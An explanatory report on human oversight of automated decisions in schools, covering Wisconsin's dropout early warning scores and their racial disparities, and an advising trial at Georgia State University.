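# Human review of automated decisions in education

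## How student-prediction systems work and where people review them

Schools and universities use software to predict how students will do. Early warning systems use student records to list students who are likely to fail, leave or not graduate on time. Related software marks essays or flags suspected cheating. All of these systems make mistakes, and institutions commonly respond to concerns about these mistakes by saying that a person makes the final decision. This reviewer may be a teacher, adviser, examiner or official. The arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an automated output, or may change it, before it takes effect. How much this protects a student depends on what the reviewer can know and do when the output arrives.

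### From a record to a decision

Ana, an invented pupil, is fourteen. Her school records her attendance, marks, suspensions and changes of school. A model, a formula fitted to the records of earlier pupils whose outcomes the school knows, turns Ana's record into a risk score, an estimate of how likely she is to have a bad outcome, in this case dropping out. Wisconsin's statewide system produces scores of this kind. If Ana's score is 0.37 and the model is well calibrated, about 37 of every 100 pupils with that score drop out.

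An official sets a threshold, say 0.30, above which the system flags a pupil. Ana's score is above it, so her name appears on a list for her counsellor, who is the reviewer. The counsellor may act on the flag by ringing Ana's parents or arranging a tutor. She may also override it, meaning depart from the automated output, because she knows that Ana missed three weeks with a broken leg and has since caught up. Outside information means facts like these, which the reviewer knows but which are missing from the model's data. If the school acts on the flag and the family objects, they can appeal, provided the school has an appeal procedure and they know that Ana was given a score.

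Some systems only produce a score. Others suggest a tutor, or enrol the pupil in a remedial class unless somebody objects. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. This distinction is useful because a school can truthfully say that a person decides even when software has made the prediction and written the recommendation, and the person only has to press a button.

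Other people's judgment also shapes the system, not only the counsellor's. *Closing the loop* (2022), an article on the human role in educational AI, divides such systems into data recording, pattern detection and adaptation to the learner, and finds human choices throughout: which data to collect, which algorithm to use, and whether the result goes to a teacher or straight into the software. Those choices affect every pupil in the school, while the counsellor's decision affects one.

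### False alarms and missed cases

Suppose Ana's school has 1,000 pupils, of whom 100 will drop out. The system flags 60 of those 100, along with 90 of the 900 who will stay.

| | Will drop out | Will stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 150 pupils on the list, 60 (40%) are correctly flagged. The other 90 are false alarms, pupils who would not have dropped out. The 40 pupils in the row below are missed cases, who drop out without being flagged.

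A list like this has some value. A flagged pupil is four times as likely to drop out as the average pupil, and more than eight times as likely as an unflagged pupil. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of the list's quality, because the system classifies 870 of the 1,000 pupils correctly, while a system that never flagged anyone would get 900 right.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a lower threshold catches 80 of the 100 future dropouts but also flags 200 of the 900 other pupils. Missed cases fall from 40 to 20, and the share of flags that are correct falls to 29%. That share is also lower when fewer pupils drop out. In a school where only 50 of 1,000 pupils will drop out, the original system would produce 30 correct flags and 95 false alarms if it still caught 60% of future dropouts and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, so 24% of its flags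 would be correct.

Which error is worse depends on the action that follows. *Closing the loop* contrasts a pupil whom a system wrongly classes as unready for higher secondary education with one who fails after the system predicted a pass. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a friendly phone call, but a great deal if it keeps a pupil out of a course.

In the table's example, the counsellor sees only the 150 flagged pupils, so she cannot find the 40 missed cases unless she also looks beyond the list. She improves the list itself only if she dismisses false alarms at a higher rate than correct flags, which requires knowing something that the score does not already reflect. If she dismisses 50 flags at random, she will on average keep 40 correct flags and 60 false alarms, and the share of correct flags will still be 40%.

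### Three places for a reviewer

A counsellor who approves each flag is in the loop in the strict sense. At ten minutes a pupil, 150 flags will take her 25 hours. A school that can't spare those hours might let the software message families by itself and ask a staff member to watch for exceptions, such as a message to a family in mourning. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, call this "human-on-the-loop" and think it suitable for low-risk systems, but they want a person in the loop for medium and high risks.

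A reviewer can also look at overall results. At the end of the year, she counts how many flagged pupils left, how many leavers the system missed, and whether the false alarms fell mostly on one group of pupils. Her review comes too late to help this year's pupils, but she is the only one of these reviewers who can see the missed cases together, and with enough authority she can change the threshold or switch the system off. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a related idea, "human-in-command", for people who keep ultimate authority over a system. Someone can hold that authority without reviewing the system, though; a head teacher may have the right to cancel the software but never have looked at how it performed.

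### Opaque data and opaque algorithms

The counsellor would like to know why the system flagged each student so that she can tell the 90 from the 60. Often she cannot find out because the output is opaque, meaning that she cannot understand it. The opacity may come from the data or the algorithm.

Ana's record shows 15 absences, which could reflect illness, truancy, a suspension entered under the same code, or a late bus that arrived after the teacher had closed the register. Clicks on a university's course website can also mislead, because a student who downloads all the reading in September and works offline will look idle. A pupil who has come from abroad may have no earlier marks, and somebody had to decide whether the model would treat the blank as a zero, an average or a separate category, but the counsellor's screen may not show which.

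An algorithm can be opaque because its vendor keeps it secret, or because it is too complex for anyone to follow. *Closing the loop* compares two experiments on this point. In one, researchers recorded every click in a simulation for learning medical diagnosis, and could identify the activities that most influenced whether a diagnosis was correct. In the other, researchers used facial-emotion detection to classify whether people were doing a game-based mathematics task or an ordinary one. The classification succeeded, but the researchers could not tell from this method which emotions mattered.

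*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists the understandability of a system separately from the interpretability of its inputs and outputs. The two need different remedies, because a school could publish a ten-line scoring formula and the counsellor would still not know what "absent" covers.

### Why a mark is easier to check than a forecast

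A reviewer can sometimes check an automated decision without knowing how the system reached it. If software gives an essay 14 out of 20, for example, a teacher can mark the essay against the same criteria and compare the scores. The check is rough, because two competent teachers may differ by a mark or two.

When the counsellor reads Ana's score on Monday, Ana has neither dropped out nor graduated, so the counsellor has no outcome to check the forecast against. Even Ana's eventual outcome won't show whether a score of 0.37 was about right, because that score is compatible with either result. Only the results of many pupils with similar scores can show that. Acting on the score makes it even harder to check. If Ana gets a tutor and graduates, the flag may have been a false alarm, or the tutor may have kept her from dropping out, and the school's records will look the same in both cases.

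The counsellor can still check that the attendance figure is correct and consider whether her outside information changes her assessment. These checks are useful, but they only test the inputs, and a forecast can be wrong even when every input is correct.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of human oversight. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

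One requirement is causal power, which means the overseer must be able to make a relevant difference. For a tool that assesses university applications, they suggest, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and forward possible problems to the provider. They do not count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which others ignore the overseer's actions by default.

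The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what they would do. This knowledge only has to be good enough for the purpose, which explains why the teacher with the essay can effectively review a model she does not understand. The counsellor with an opaque forecast is in a much weaker position, even if she has full power to override it.

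Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. It includes staying attentive, and Sterz and colleagues regard oversight as ineffective where the work is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. Reviewing a hundred flags a week could be such work. Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk. Their example is a racist who oversees a university admission system and deliberately overwrites outputs that rank people of colour highly. Such a person may still have the power, knowledge and self-control that effective oversight also requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on these four conditions, concedes that good interface design may not stop people with ill intentions from overseeing badly.

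The conditions come from conceptual analysis and do not show how many real reviewers meet them. Effectiveness is also a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of it a given setting requires. On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. A counsellor who lacks the knowledge to judge a forecast is therefore not responsible for failing to correct it, regardless of her job description. Kandikatla and Radeljić report a related worry from medicine that clinicians and patients become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for an opaque system's failures.

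There is a little experimental evidence on how it feels to lack a meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study built around a drone crash, participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Overseeing a drone is very different from advising a pupil, but the result gives some reason to think that a reviewer whose overrides have no effect will also feel that she knows less.

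Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong, threatens epistemic access in particular. Sterz and colleagues quote a somewhat wider definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition also covers reviewers who never look for the evidence. The bias is most likely with systems that usually work well, because it is rational for reviewers to direct their attention elsewhere. Reviewers can also make the opposite error and override accurate outputs.

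A counsellor who accepts a forecast because she has no way to test it is uninformed rather than biased, and warning her about automation bias will not give her the information she needs.

*Closing the loop* argues that when a teacher and a system reach the same conclusion, it is more likely to be correct, and that when they disagree, the disagreement may expose an error. This is true to the extent that the teacher has judged independently. But Sterz and colleagues point out that people who see a score first tend to notice the facts that fit it, and give the example of a judge who sees a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending. Deciding before seeing the output seems to reduce this effect, but people like systems that make them do so less. A reviewer who must file a report on every override may also let through outputs that she would otherwise have changed.

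### How the safeguard became official advice

The idea that a person should have the last word extends beyond schools. Sterz and colleagues cite Ben Green's analysis of 41 policy documents from around the world, which found calls to limit fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion. The US Department of Education made the idea official advice in May 2023, in *AI and the Future of Teaching and Learning*. Its first recommendation was to "emphasize humans-in-the-loop", with teachers and other people involved "whenever AI is applied". The department also wanted systems that people could inspect, have explained to them and override. Klein (2023), in *Teachers Must Be Central to Unlocking How AI Can Improve Learning*, wrote that the report's central contention was that teachers need ultimate power over how schools use the technology. The department compared using AI to riding an electric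 bike, with the rider fully aware and fully in control. It is less clear whether a counsellor using a risk score has the same awareness and control.

The federal position has since loosened. In March 2025 the Trump administration abolished the office behind the report, and the office's publications went offline, K-12 Dive reported, though a European association keeps copies. In July the department told grantees that federal money could pay for predictive models that help educators identify students who need support. One of the department's principles for responsible use was that AI initiatives should be "educator-led", a vaguer phrase than "in the loop", according to Campus Technology's *ED Issues Guidance on the Use of Federal Grant Funds* (2025).

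The US Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026), which sets out the kinds of AI project that its grant competitions may favour, does not require a person to review automated outputs. One commenter had asked the department to require documentation of data sources, limitations and biases wherever AI affects high-stakes decisions such as grading and placement. The department declined, saying that existing rules already covered documentation, and left safety requirements to states and localities. In December 2026 it rescinded 118 guidance documents (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*), including one on AI bias (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*).

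Some states still give the older advice. North Dakota tells its schools that AI outputs "must always be reviewed by humans for accuracy, relevance, and fairness".

The most recent international statement is a declaration on AI and education that ministers and delegates from 23 countries adopted at UNESCO's 2026 Digital Learning Week. 穆 (2026), in *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》*, lists the declaration's eight priorities. They include auditable systems, training for teachers before AI is introduced in their classrooms, and governments' capacity to evaluate the systems, monitor them and stop using them where necessary. None of the eight priorities calls for a person to approve each decision.

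## Wisconsin's dropout risk scores

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. Until 2023, DEWS gave schools a forecast for each pupil in the middle grades, and school staff decided how to respond.

In 2011, DPI requested $20 million for grants to struggling districts, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a summary of the American technology news organisation's investigation. Scott Walker, then the governor, cut nearly $800 million from state school funding, including the grant money. DPI then turned to predicting dropout risk, hoping to narrow the state's racial gaps, which are among the widest in the country. In 2022, 94% of White students graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic and 71% of Black students.

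### From forty inputs to three colours

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023; published in conference proceedings in 2025) lists the system's more than 40 inputs. Some describe the pupil's school record, such as attendance, state test scores, days suspended and the number of schools attended that year. Others are race, gender, disability, knowledge of English, and whether the family's income is low enough for free or reduced-price school lunches. The rest describe the pupil's year group, including its size, its average test scores and the percentage who are not White.

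DPI trained a new model every year for each grade, using the five most recent cohorts whose graduation results it had. Those results take years to arrive, so the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used data on pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Each model combined several machine-learning methods, including large collections of decision trees, so counsellors had no short formula to follow.

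DEWS gave each pupil a score from 0 to 100, the estimated percentage chance of graduating within four years of entering high school. A higher score therefore meant a lower risk. Ana, the invented pupil with a 0.37 risk of dropping out, would score roughly 63.

Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the help page for the portal where staff saw the scores, explains how the system turned scores into labels. The threshold was 78.5, and every score had a margin of error, usually about 3 points. Pupils were labelled high risk (red) if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, and low risk (green) if their score minus the margin was above it. All other pupils were labelled moderate risk (yellow). With a margin of 3, a score of 75 was red, 76 was yellow and 82 was green.

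DPI chose the threshold of 78.5 early on to balance the number of pupils in each category, but schools could use a different one. About 11% of pupils had a red label each year and 6% a yellow one. Pupils with too little data had no score, and DPI warned schools that a blank did not mean a pupil was safe.

DPI published scores for grades six to nine, roughly ages 11 to 15. Perdomo and colleagues refer to grades five to eight, probably because each score used the previous year's records.

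### What the state told schools

Wisconsin DPI's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, a fact sheet for schools, lists attendance, discipline, changes of school and test results as the data behind the scores. It does not mention race, gender or income. The dashboard's help page refers to "a combination of student demographic attributes" but doesn't name them. The Markup found that the DEWS Action Guide, the state's guide to using the predictions, also left out race, gender and lunch status. A counsellor who had read the guide and the fact sheet could reasonably have believed that a red label reflected only what a pupil had done.

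DPI compared a flag to a "check engine" light, a sign that somebody should take a closer look. It advised schools to combine the score with current marks, attendance and local knowledge, to consider involving parents, and to deal with red labels before yellow ones. Schools did not have to follow this advice. DPI gave them no prescriptive guidelines for acting on a score and did not systematically collect data on what they did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). In principle, school staff had complete control, because a DEWS label had no effect until one of them acted on it.

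DPI helped organise on-site training and kept many materials online, but the educators who spoke to The Markup said they had received little training in how the predictions worked. Sara Croney, who ran the Maple School District, recalled that the state "just handed us the data" and left schools to work out what it meant. In Racine, middle schools once used DEWS to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. DEWS predicted late graduation, not violence, and a false alarm used in this way could harm a pupil.

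It is unclear how many schools used the scores. Perdomo and colleagues found that about two-thirds of districts logged on to the portal at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, but districts may have logged on without using the scores. In an informal survey by The Markup, only 38% of the 80 districts that responded said they used the predictions, and those 80 are a small part of the state's total of at least 400. Larger districts logged on more often. Perdomo and colleagues think small rural schools need DEWS less because their teachers know the pupils personally.

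### How well the labels sorted pupils

Perdomo and colleagues, who had access to DPI's data and models, studied about 215,000 pupils with eighth-grade scores and known graduation results. Nearly 97% of pupils with green labels graduated on time, compared with 83% of those with yellow labels and just under 70% of those with red labels.

So the labels separated pupils by risk. Another test compares the scores of two pupils picked at random, one who graduated on time and one who did not. The on-time graduate had the higher score about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Knowles, who designed the system, had estimated 86% in his paper describing it, *Of Needles and Haystacks* (2015).

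For a counsellor, the same results mean about seven in ten red labels looked like false alarms, though some of those pupils may have graduated because their school helped them. Applying the graduation rates to 1,000 eighth-graders also gives a rough estimate of the missed cases.

| Label | Pupils | Graduate on time | Do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Yellow | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Green | 830 | 805 | 25 |

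The table is approximate, and its implied overall graduation rate of 93% is somewhat above the state's actual rate of about 90%. On these figures, about half of the pupils who will not graduate on time have red labels. DPI promised in its fact sheet to identify "over 6 in 10" of them, which matches the table only if yellow labels count too. More than a third of these pupils have green labels.

The numerical scores were less reliable than the colours. DPI told schools that a pupil with a score of 60 resembled earlier pupils who had graduated on time 60% of the time. But Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores consistently understated pupils' chances. Among non-White pupils with a score of around 60, about 80% graduated on time. They call this error benign, because pupils with higher scores still graduated more often and schools mainly used the scores to rank pupils. The error matters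 more if a counsellor takes the score literally, because she would think one of these pupils had a 40% chance of not graduating on time when the real chance was nearer 20%.

### Did a red label help?

If DEWS worked as intended, a pupil labelled red would get extra help, making the forecast less likely to come true. Perdomo and colleagues tested this with regression discontinuity, a method used when a sharp threshold decides who gets a treatment. Simply comparing the graduation rates of red and yellow pupils cannot test it, because the red pupils were at greater risk to begin with.

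Two pupils might score 75.4 and 75.6, each with a margin of 3 points. Adding the margin gives 78.4 and 78.6, so the first pupil's label is red and the second's is yellow. The pupils are almost identical, but DPI advises their school to attend to the first one sooner. If pupils just on the red side of the threshold graduate more often than those just on the yellow side, the label is the likely cause.

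Two pupils prove nothing, so the researchers took everyone whose score plus margin was within one point of 78.5, in districts that used the portal at least once a year. There were 1,888 of them. Even within this narrow band, pupils with higher scores may be more likely to graduate. To allow for that, the researchers fitted a straight line to the results on each side of the threshold and measured the gap between the two lines at 78.5. The equation is

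graduated = a + τ × red + b × (u − 78.5) + c × red × (u − 78.5)

Here u is the score plus the margin, "graduated" is 1 for a pupil who graduates on time and 0 for one who does not, and "red" is 1 for a red label and 0 for a yellow one. At the threshold the last two terms are zero, so τ is the effect of a red label instead of a yellow one.

The method would give misleading results if someone had deliberately moved pupils across the threshold, or if the pupils on either side differed in other ways. The researchers found no suspicious bunching of scores near the threshold, and pupils on both sides had similar attendance, family income and rates of disability.

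| Comparison | Pupils | Change in on-time graduation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow, within 1 point of threshold | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Red or yellow, within 0.5 points | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| Red or yellow, within 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Yellow or green, within 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

The main estimate is an increase of about 5 points, which would be a large effect for a coloured label. It is roughly the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation in Wisconsin and one at the 85th. But the 95% interval runs from −2 to 12, so the label may have had no effect or even done slight harm. The interval is wide because fewer than 1% of the pupils in the study were this close to the threshold. The estimate also halves when the band widens to two points. Perdomo and colleagues consider their conclusions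 robust to the choice of band, which is fair in that all the intervals include zero, but I would not put much weight on the 5-point estimate.

If DEWS changed what happened to pupils, its output should help to predict graduation even for a model that already has all the inputs. Researchers also tested this and found that the output did not help. This is weak evidence that DEWS had no effect, though, because the inputs almost completely determine the output and leave it little to add.

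The main estimate applies only to pupils near the threshold. It cannot show what a red label did for a pupil with a score of 30, or whether schools with DEWS did better than they would have without it. Answering the second question would take trials like those researchers have run on other early warning systems. To explain why the effect was not clearer, Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn a label into useful help. This is plausible but hard to check without systematic records of what schools did.

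### Targeting schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores. They trained two new models on the records of about 160,000 eighth-graders and tested them on about 40,000 others. One model used all the available data, including each pupil's attendance, test scores and race. The other used only data about the pupil's surroundings, such as the make-up of the year group, the district's spending per pupil and the median income of the area.

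The researchers took the 11% of pupils with the worst forecasts from each model, the same share that DEWS labeled red. The on-time graduation rate was 61% in the group chosen with individual data and 68% in the group chosen by surroundings alone. The second figure is close to the rate among pupils DEWS labeled red.

The individual model does find pupils at greater risk. But suppose some form of help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. A pupil whose chance is already 98% cannot gain that much, but pupils at 61% or 68% can. If the state helps 1,000 pupils at either of those two levels, about 50 more will graduate, so the model's extra accuracy produces no additional graduates. The same reasoning applies to any other effect from −2 to 12 points.

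Pupils' surroundings predict graduation so well in Wisconsin because its districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Pupils at the same school tend to have similar chances of graduating, and five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. More than 90% of the pupils in those five schools qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Adding all the data on individual pupils to a model that already had the data on surroundings reduced its squared error by only about 10%.

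The argument depends on help doing as much good in one group as in the other. Perdomo and colleagues point out that DEWS chose pupils for help according to their chance of graduating, and that they found no clear difference in the label's effect for girls, non-White pupils or pupils from poorer families. But those estimates all come from pupils near the DEWS threshold, so they are weak evidence about pupils at much higher risk. The effect of help could also differ between the two groups because pupils chosen with individual data had test scores about 1.1 standard deviations below average, compared with 0.7 for the others, and missed more school. A reading tutor might achieve more with the weaker readers, but Perdomo and colleagues think it plausible that help would do more for the stronger group, since those pupils are closer to graduating.

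Targeting by surroundings also misses struggling pupils in successful districts. In the test data, 10% of pupils had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but were not in the high-risk group chosen by surroundings. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these pupils attend better-resourced schools, whose staff are more likely to have time for them. Staff there may have more time, but they would have to identify these pupils without a score.

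Directing help to schools is cheaper and easier to explain, and it allows for help that can't be targeted by labelling individual students, such as smaller classes. The counsellor also doesn't have to judge an opaque forecast about Ana, because the help goes to her school. In this way the approach resembles the district grants that DPI wanted in 2011. Perdomo and colleagues think their findings may hold in similar Midwestern states, such as Minnesota or Illinois, but they warn against applying them to places as different as New York City without further work.

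### The Markup's investigation

The Markup published its investigation in April 2023. In *DEWS and CCREWS district data*, its reporter, Feathers, had used the state's open records law to request the number of pupils of each race with each label in each district from 2012 to 2021. The Markup also examined unpublished DPI research, surveyed districts and interviewed students and officials.

It found that nearly three-quarters of DEWS's predictions that a student would not graduate on time were wrong, close to the 70% that follows from Perdomo and colleagues' figures. It also found that the predictions were wrong at significantly greater rates for Black and Hispanic students than for White students, and that the state had known since 2021 that they were unfair. Working from the researchers' results before publication, it reported that DEWS had had no effect on graduation rates for students labeled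 high risk. That claim was too strong, because the version Perdomo and colleagues released that September supports only the conclusion that they could not rule out an effect of zero.

The Markup's investigation added accounts from inside schools. Staff in Cudahy, a suburb of Milwaukee, said that they had not known about the predictions but that their counsellors were "excited about this resource". After reading the findings, the district's superintendent wrote that they had changed her perspective.

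Most students had never heard of DEWS. Christopher Lyons, a Black student who had graduated in Kenosha the year before, said it made students of color feel "like they automatically have less". Kennise Perry, who had attended schools in Milwaukee and Waukesha, credited her success to people who had given her a second chance, and thought a high-risk label denied students one.

Two Black students at Cudahy High School, Townsend and Maurice Newton, later objected at greater length in *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (Townsend, 2023). Townsend argued that the state should use its statistics to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling the children there. Newton wrote that the label discourages students who are already struggling, and that test scores and behaviour do not always explain why people leave school. A counsellor might know that Newton had three jobs, was earning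 college credits and said his mother kept him on course, but DEWS had no input for these facts.

Townsend's account is also a reason not to assume that a person will correct software's mistakes. After a year in which her marks fluctuated, her counsellor declined to recommend her for advanced courses. Townsend does not suggest that DEWS influenced this decision. Her parents and Newton encouraged her to apply anyway, and she was enjoying both courses when she wrote the account.

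The use of race in the scores also raised a legal objection. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) that a government's use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropout seems to be such an interest, but the case for using race is weaker if the risk labels do not prevent students from dropping out.

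DPI declined to answer The Markup's questions about DEWS but sent a short statement. Its spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, wrote, "The data analysis isn't racist. It's math that reflects our systems." She argued that the education system was systemically racist, which was why DPI needed tools like DEWS. When The Markup presented its findings, she replied that The Markup had fundamentally misunderstood DEWS, but she did not explain how.

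Swetz's argument has some merit, because a model that ignored real differences in graduation rates would predict worse and might lead to less help for the pupils who need it. But it doesn't address whether the errors affected some pupils more than others, or why the material for schools left out race.

### Two ways to measure error by race

Perdomo and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about race. They compared scores with actual graduation rates and found that DEWS was more accurate for non-White students than for White students. Where 80% of students graduated on time, White students had scores of around 35 and non-White students had scores of around 60. Both scores were too low, but the score for non-White students was closer to the actual rate.

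This comparison leaves out how many future graduates in each group had a red label. An example can show this with two invented groups of 1,000 students each, whose graduation rates are about as far apart as those of White and Black students in Wisconsin.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 950 | 750 |
| Have a red label | 60 | 300 |
| Have a red label but graduate on time | 48 | 200 |
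| Share of red labels that are false alarms | 80% | 67% |
| Share of graduates who had a red label | 5% | 27% |

A red label is correct more often for pupils in group B than for those in group A. Yet a pupil in group B who will graduate is about five times as likely to have a red label as a similar pupil in group A.

The Markup's summary does not specify which share it compared by race. Perdomo and colleagues found that White students graduated more often than non-White students with the same score, which suggests that a red label was less reliable for a White student. The Markup's finding is much easier to reconcile with theirs if it refers to the share in the bottom row.

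If a red label leads to tutoring, a school that starts with the lowest scores will reach White students before non-White students at equal risk. Perdomo and colleagues warn about this, although they say it is unclear whether DEWS made existing gaps worse. If the label leads to lower expectations or a separate classroom, it harms labelled pupils who would have graduated anyway, and group B has far more of them. A counsellor could not have seen either pattern in her own list of names, but DPI could have, because it had the statewide results.

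### The pause since 2023

DPI removed the scores from its portal on 12 October 2023, about six months after The Markup's report. In a letter to district administrators, DPI called this a pause while it explored tools that would "meet the current needs of school staff", and told schools to keep using local data to prevent dropout. The letter did not mention race or the investigation.

In August 2026, nearly three years later, the dashboard's help page still carried a notice that DPI was evaluating the future of its early warning systems, and DPI did not include DEWS in its menu of current dashboards. DPI's *WISEdash Release Notes Archive* mentions no return or replacement between August 2025 and January 2026. In March 2026, DPI was still advising administrators on another page to explore the DEWS indicators, apparently because nobody had updated the text.

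In 2024–25, 92% of students graduated on time, the highest rate since the current measure began in 2009–10, according to Wisconsin DPI's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. Most of those students were in the middle grades while DEWS was still running, so the rate does not show that schools can do without it.

### What a counsellor could check

Suppose Ana's counsellor had opened the portal while DEWS was running and found a red label beside Ana's name. The counsellor could not have followed the model, but she could have used the score to see whether Ana was almost in the yellow range, as with a 75, or far from it, as with a 40, as long as she did not read the number as a literal percentage.

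She could also see separate risk ratings for attendance, discipline, changes of school and test results. The attendance rating was low for up to 12 days of absence in the previous school year, moderate up to 20 and high above that, whatever the reason for the absence. Ana's 15 absences would put her in the moderate band. Her counsellor knows that she missed three weeks (15 school days) with a broken leg, so the injury explains the whole rating.

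Reviewers also need to check the dates of the records, which came from the previous school year and sometimes from earlier. The state held no exams in spring 2020, so DPI based the test component of eighth-graders' 2020–21 scores on exams they had taken in sixth grade. A counsellor could compare those results with the pupil's current marks.

If all four ratings were low and the label was still red, the pupil's school or demographic data would probably account for much of the forecast. Nothing in the fact sheet would have led the counsellor to suspect this. Even if she knew that race and family income were among the inputs, she could not have worked out how much they had lowered the score.

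She could also ask colleagues about pupils with green labels or no score. For each pupil on the red list, she could record what the school did and whether the pupil graduated on time.

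## Academic advisers at Georgia State University

Wisconsin kept no systematic record of what counsellors did after seeing a red label, so nobody can tell how often a fact like Ana's broken leg changed a decision. Georgia State University in Atlanta has such records for a small group of academic advisers, who help students choose courses and finish their degrees. The records come from a randomised trial and are the strongest field evidence that people add something to an algorithm.

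### The trial and its results

The trial, Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), began in autumn 2016 at 11 large public universities in the United States. More than 10,000 students took part, all from low-income families or among the first in their family to go to college. A randomly chosen half had a dedicated adviser, who regularly went over their degree plans, received alerts when students seemed to be going off course, and contacted them with advice. The other half had their university's ordinary advising.

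*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 1,037 students at Georgia State, 520 of them in the treatment group. Five specially trained advisers, with three working at any one time, held 5,269 meetings with the treatment group, about ten for each student. Each adviser had about 150 students, half the usual number at Georgia State. The university's early warning system included a risk predictor inside Navigate, a commercial product from EAB. Advisers could see the predictor's output, but students could not. Advisers decided what, if anything, to do about each student and could choose from 20 kinds of advice.

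The trial's independent evaluator analysed 964 of the Georgia State students, leaving out those who proved ineligible or withdrew. The results below come from Ithaka S+R's 2021 evaluation and its *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (2023).

| Outcome at Georgia State | Ordinary advising | MAAPS advising | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average after four years | 2.94 | 3.10 | +0.16 |
| Credits earned after four years | 85.5 | 91.1 | +5.6 |
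| Graduated within four years | 29% | 33% | +4 points (not significant) |
| Graduated within six years | 61% | 68% | +7 points |

The six-year result has a reported p-value of 0.018, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 13 points. This is stronger evidence of an effect than Wisconsin's estimate for a red label, whose interval included zero.

Black students account for nearly all of the gain. Their six-year graduation rate was 70% with MAAPS advising and 55% without it, while the rates for other students were 69% and 68%. Georgia State does not use race in its alerts. Ithaka S+R suggests that Black students may have benefited more because they had more contact with their advisers. But the difference was only about two contacts per student over four years (23.3 against 21.2), which seems too small to explain a gap this large.

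### Why the other ten universities saw no gain

The treatment had no significant positive effect at any of the other ten universities. Across all 11, 70% of students in each group graduated within six years. At the University of California, Riverside, the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled was 5 points lower in the treatment group, though a small number of students still enrolled in spring 2022 accounted for most of that gap.

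Ithaka S+R mainly blame how these universities ran the programme. At eight of them, students kept an adviser in their own department and had a MAAPS adviser as well. Departmental advisers questioned why the MAAPS advisers were there, and students often preferred the adviser they already had. A few universities had no working alert system for the first half of the programme, and at others advisers had to search the data themselves. Six universities had lost advisers or other staff by the end of the second year, which pushed caseloads well above 150.

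All ten of the other universities also stopped the advising after three years, when the grant for it ended. Oregon State and Purdue had shown early gains, but Ithaka S+R found that these had faded by the end of the fourth year. Georgia State continued for at least a fourth year (the evaluators give both 2020 and 2022 as the end date). It already had a central advising office and routinely contacted students before they asked for help, and the evaluators thought its alert tools were better than those elsewhere. Its advisers did not contact students more often than advisers at the other universities.

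These explanations are plausible, but the evaluators proposed them after seeing the results, which could also be due to chance. They tested two outcomes at each of 11 universities and counted any p-value below 0.10 as significant. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 22 such tests, and they found two, the gain in graduation at Georgia State and the loss at Riverside. The four-year grades are stronger evidence of an effect at Georgia State, because their p-value of 0.001 would be rare by chance even across 11 universities.

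### A test for outside information

Even if the gain was real, it could have come from the software, the advisers' judgment or the extra time they had. Schechtman and colleagues checked the advisers' logs for signs of judgment, particularly the use of outside information, with a test that other researchers had developed in medicine.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) examines 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors use a standard score, based on nine facts about a patient, to help decide whom to admit to hospital. The doctors' own decisions were correct for 55% of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60%, and would have caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99%.

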